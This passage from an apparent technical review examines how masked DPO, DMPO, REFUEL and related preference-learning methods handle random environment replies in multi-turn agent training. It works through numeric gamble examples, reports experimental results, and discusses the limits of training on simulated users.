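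| Gemma 1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

Masking improved every result by 1.1 to 2.5 points. A likely cause is that the reference model spreads probability over several possible interpreter outputs, so unmasked DPO can reduce its loss by lowering the probability of an error message instead of the faulty code. Optimism about luck can't explain the improvement, because code nearly always determines its output. Xiong and colleagues also observed that bad code sometimes produced long, strange messages, and they argue that learning to predict these messages harms reasoning.

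Updating the reference model after each iteration mattered more than masking in the experiment. For the first Gemma model, keeping the reference model fixed lowered the results of masked DPO to 79.9 and 48.0, below those of the unmasked version.

### Preference methods for several turns

A shortcut for deriving the masked loss is to put the probabilities of whole trajectories into DPO's formula, where the environment's true probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. Xiong and colleagues point out that the resulting loss doesn't always lead to the optimal policy. They call their masked method M-DPO and state that it is valid only for deterministic transitions.

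Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, try to cancel the unwanted terms by changing the objective. Their method, DMPO, penalises the divergence between how often the trained and reference models visit each state-action pair, instead of the divergence between their choices in each state. The best distribution of visits then has a single normalising constant for all states, and dividing each trajectory's reward by a measure of its length makes the constant cancel. The final loss is masked DPO with a weight on each turn:

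$$\phi(t,T) = \gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}, \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and five turns, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16.

The derivation repeats the trajectory model's mistake, because it optimises over visit distributions that may be impossible for any policy to produce. Shi and colleagues write that no loss function can "rigorously optimize the RL objective" in dynamic environments in general, but they regard DMPO as a good approximation. DMPO doesn't correct for luck. It always gives the first turn a weight of 1, so its result on the gamble is 34%, the same as masked DPO's.

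Shi and colleagues tested DMPO in three text-based environments: a simulated shopping site (WebShop), elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). When the rejected trajectories included repetitive and meaningless ones, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons. Most differences were small. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the average reward on WebShop was 0.666 for DMPO and 0.641 for DPO, but on familiar ALFWorld tasks it was 0.433 for DMPO and 0.474 for DPO. Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to DMPO's lower weight on noisy later turns, which is unrelated to random transitions.

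Even with masking, the way developers choose pairs can reintroduce optimism. Tajwar and colleagues built ten groups of tasks, including word games, customer service and a bandit problem in which the model tries slot machines with random payouts. In four groups, another language model writes the environment's replies. For each task, they sampled many attempts and paired the best one with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. They then trained the model with masked DPO plus a term that rewards imitating the best attempts.

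Taking the best of many attempts selects for luck, and masking can't undo that. In the gamble with the prize of 5, with luck drawn anew for each attempt, at least one of 20 attempts is a winning gamble in 64% of cases, and that gamble becomes the preferred trajectory. A model trained with masked DPO then gambles 49% of the time, and the imitation term alone would lead to 64%. With 100 attempts per task, the model trained with masked DPO gambles 99% of the time.

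Some methods change the objective. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) assumes a random environment and people who compare entire conversations, and it defines action values by these preferences instead of a reward. Under that objective, Masked DPO is not wrong to reject a gamble that wins 34% of comparisons, even if the prize is 50. Rejecting it is an error only if the developer cares about average reward.

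### Fitting differences in reward

Gao and colleagues handle random replies correctly for average reward. Their method, REFUEL, runs a conversation up to a randomly chosen turn, then lets the current model $\pi_k$ answer twice from the same prefix $s$ and continues both conversations to the end. With $y$ and $y'$ for the two answers and $R$ and $R'$ for the final rewards, it minimises

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_k(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_k(y' \mid s)}\Big] - (R - R')\Big)^2,$$

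where $\eta$ sets the size of the update. Squared error is lowest at the mean, so random replies average out, and the fitted difference is the difference between the two answers' expected rewards. On the gamble, starting from equal probabilities with $\eta = 1$, REFUEL gives 0.38 for the prize of 5 and 0.98 for the prize of 50.

REFUEL needs numerical rewards, though, which it takes from a reward model. Its action values also assume that the current model writes the later turns. The first update starts from the reference model, so it has the same kind of target as TDPO, based on $Q_{\text{ref}}$. REFUEL then repeats the update with new conversations, so later targets are no longer based on $Q_{\text{ref}}$.

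In the main experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated the user, and an 8-billion-parameter one learned to answer over five turns. GPT-4 compared its answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over the turns. The squared-error column shows REBEL, the single-turn method on which REFUEL builds, except in the last row, which shows REFUEL after two rounds.

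| Turns trained | Earlier turns from | New answers | DPO | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | dataset | no | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| Last | dataset | yes | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| Last | current model | yes | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Any | dataset | yes | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| Any | current model | yes | | 56.6 |

No user reply follows the last turn, so luck can't affect comparisons of that turn, and the two losses did about equally well there. When training covered earlier turns, squared error had a win rate 1.5 points higher. Both results fit the identity's prediction, but the evidence is weak because a win rate on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points.

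Most of REFUEL's advantage probably comes from training on the model's own conversations, which are like those it will have in use. REFUEL kept its lead in an experiment where the user's questions came from a dataset and didn't depend on the answers, so both conversations in a pair had the same questions. In that experiment, it won 79.6% of comparisons on the UltraInteract dataset, while the best version of REBEL won 73.4%.

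### When tools are almost deterministic

For most tool use with bounded rewards, luck causes only a tiny error in the reward difference that masked DPO fits. Suppose a tool leads to a correct answer worth 1 but fails at random 1% of the time, and both a failure and an answer from memory are worth 0. The true difference in average reward is 0.99, and masked DPO fits 0.988. When the luck is small, the error is at most about half the variance of the luck.

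The effect depends on the variance in value, so even a rare outcome matters if it is bad enough. For example, a command might usually have a reward of 2 but destroy a database once in 1,000 uses, for a reward of −10,000. Its average reward is about −8. Against a safe alternative with a reward of 1, the soft-optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ uses the command 0.01% of the time. Masked DPO uses it 73% of the time, because the command wins most comparisons.

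Tasks with right or wrong answers are safer for a different reason. If developers pair correct attempts with incorrect ones, as Xiong and colleagues do, a choice with a higher success rate is preferred in more of the pairs. Suppose two tools lead to correct answers 99% and 90% of the time, with independent failures. In pairs with one correct and one incorrect attempt, the better tool is preferred 11 times as often as the other. Masked DPO therefore ranks the tools correctly, though it greatly exaggerates the difference of 0.09 in their average reward.

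### Averaging rollouts and learning values

Masked DPO does better when rewards are averaged before they are compared. Each label in the table compares the safe payment with the average of several runs of the gamble. Collecting more comparisons of single results doesn't help, because the 34% figure already assumes an unlimited number of them.

| Runs averaged per label | Prize of 5 | Prize of 50 |
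|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited | 0.38 | 0.98 |

Ten runs are enough for the small prize, but the large one needs many more. REFUEL avoids the bias using single runs, but the noise remains. With the prize of 50, a single reward difference has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 15, so estimating the mean with a standard error of 1 takes 225 pairs.

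If the model makes further choices after the environment's reply, no single way of averaging complete rollouts gives the soft-optimal value. That value takes an ordinary average over the environment's text but the logarithm of averaged exponentials over the model's own text. Ordinary averaging gives the right value for the gamble but undervalues a first A in the four-response example. Averaging exponentials corrects the value of the first A but overvalues the gamble. The shortcut Zhou and colleagues use to learn $Q^*$ from finished responses therefore works only when transitions are deterministic.

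A learned value function can separate the two kinds of averaging. Xiong and colleagues suggest training one with the soft Bellman equations, using it to estimate each trajectory's luck, and adding the difference in luck to DPO's formula as a margin. With exact values, this recovers 0.38 and 0.98 on the two gambles. The method also tolerates some error. If the network estimates the value of a win of 50 as only 40, the policy still takes that gamble 95% of the time. But $V^*$ depends on the policy being trained, so the two have to be learned together. Xiong and colleagues remark that this makes the distinction between direct preference learning and reinforcement learning less clear, and they leave the method to future work.

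Another solution is to train a separate reward model that takes the environment's text as input. It can learn different rewards for winning and losing from the same comparisons that mislead masked DPO, and reinforcement learning then averages over the actual probabilities of those outcomes. The theoretical version of Xiong and colleagues' algorithm similarly fits a reward and a model of the transitions, then plans with both, and its guarantee covers random transitions.

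The comparisons must still show how large the rewards are. People prefer a prize of 10 to the safe payment 99.99% of the time and a prize of 50 slightly more often, so these comparisons barely distinguish the two prizes. Yet the soft-optimal policy chooses a 10% chance of the smaller prize half the time and a 10% chance of the larger prize 98% of the time. Telling the two prizes apart would require comparisons with intermediate prizes.

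### Simulated users

Repeated rollouts require going back to the same point. Gao and colleagues note that this is easy for text, because a developer can feed the partial conversation to the model again. But a real customer can't answer the same message twice as though for the first time, and a tool can't take back an email it has sent. Using real tools can also be expensive. *ZeroSearch* puts the cost of about 64,000 Google queries at $587, compared with $18 to $35 for running a simulated search engine on rented processors.

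Developers therefore rely on simulated users, but averaging over their replies gives the right values only if the simulator replies as real people do. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) compared the total number of words written by simulated and real shoppers. For one type of simulator, the variance of this total relative to that of real shoppers grew by a factor of about 1.42 with each turn, or about 4 over four turns. More rollouts would give a more precise estimate of that simulator's average, but would not bring the average closer to that of real shoppers.

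*UserProxyBench* (2026) paired the same fixed agent with seven simulated users. On the 374 tasks that the agent completed with all seven, its average number of turns varied by 26% depending on the user, and the number of questions it asked varied by 25%. In successful conversations with users who revealed too much, the agent asked fewer questions, made about one fewer tool call, and earned the same reward. Training on these conversations would reinforce gathering less information, although the benchmark didn't test trained agents.

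Training an agent with a less helpful simulated user doesn't reliably make it better at serving such users. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) kept the task and reward fixed and varied how much of the user's reply reached the agent during training. Agents trained with less informative users served those users no better than agents trained with fully informative ones did. This held whether the less informative users were present throughout training, mixed with others, or made gradually more difficult.
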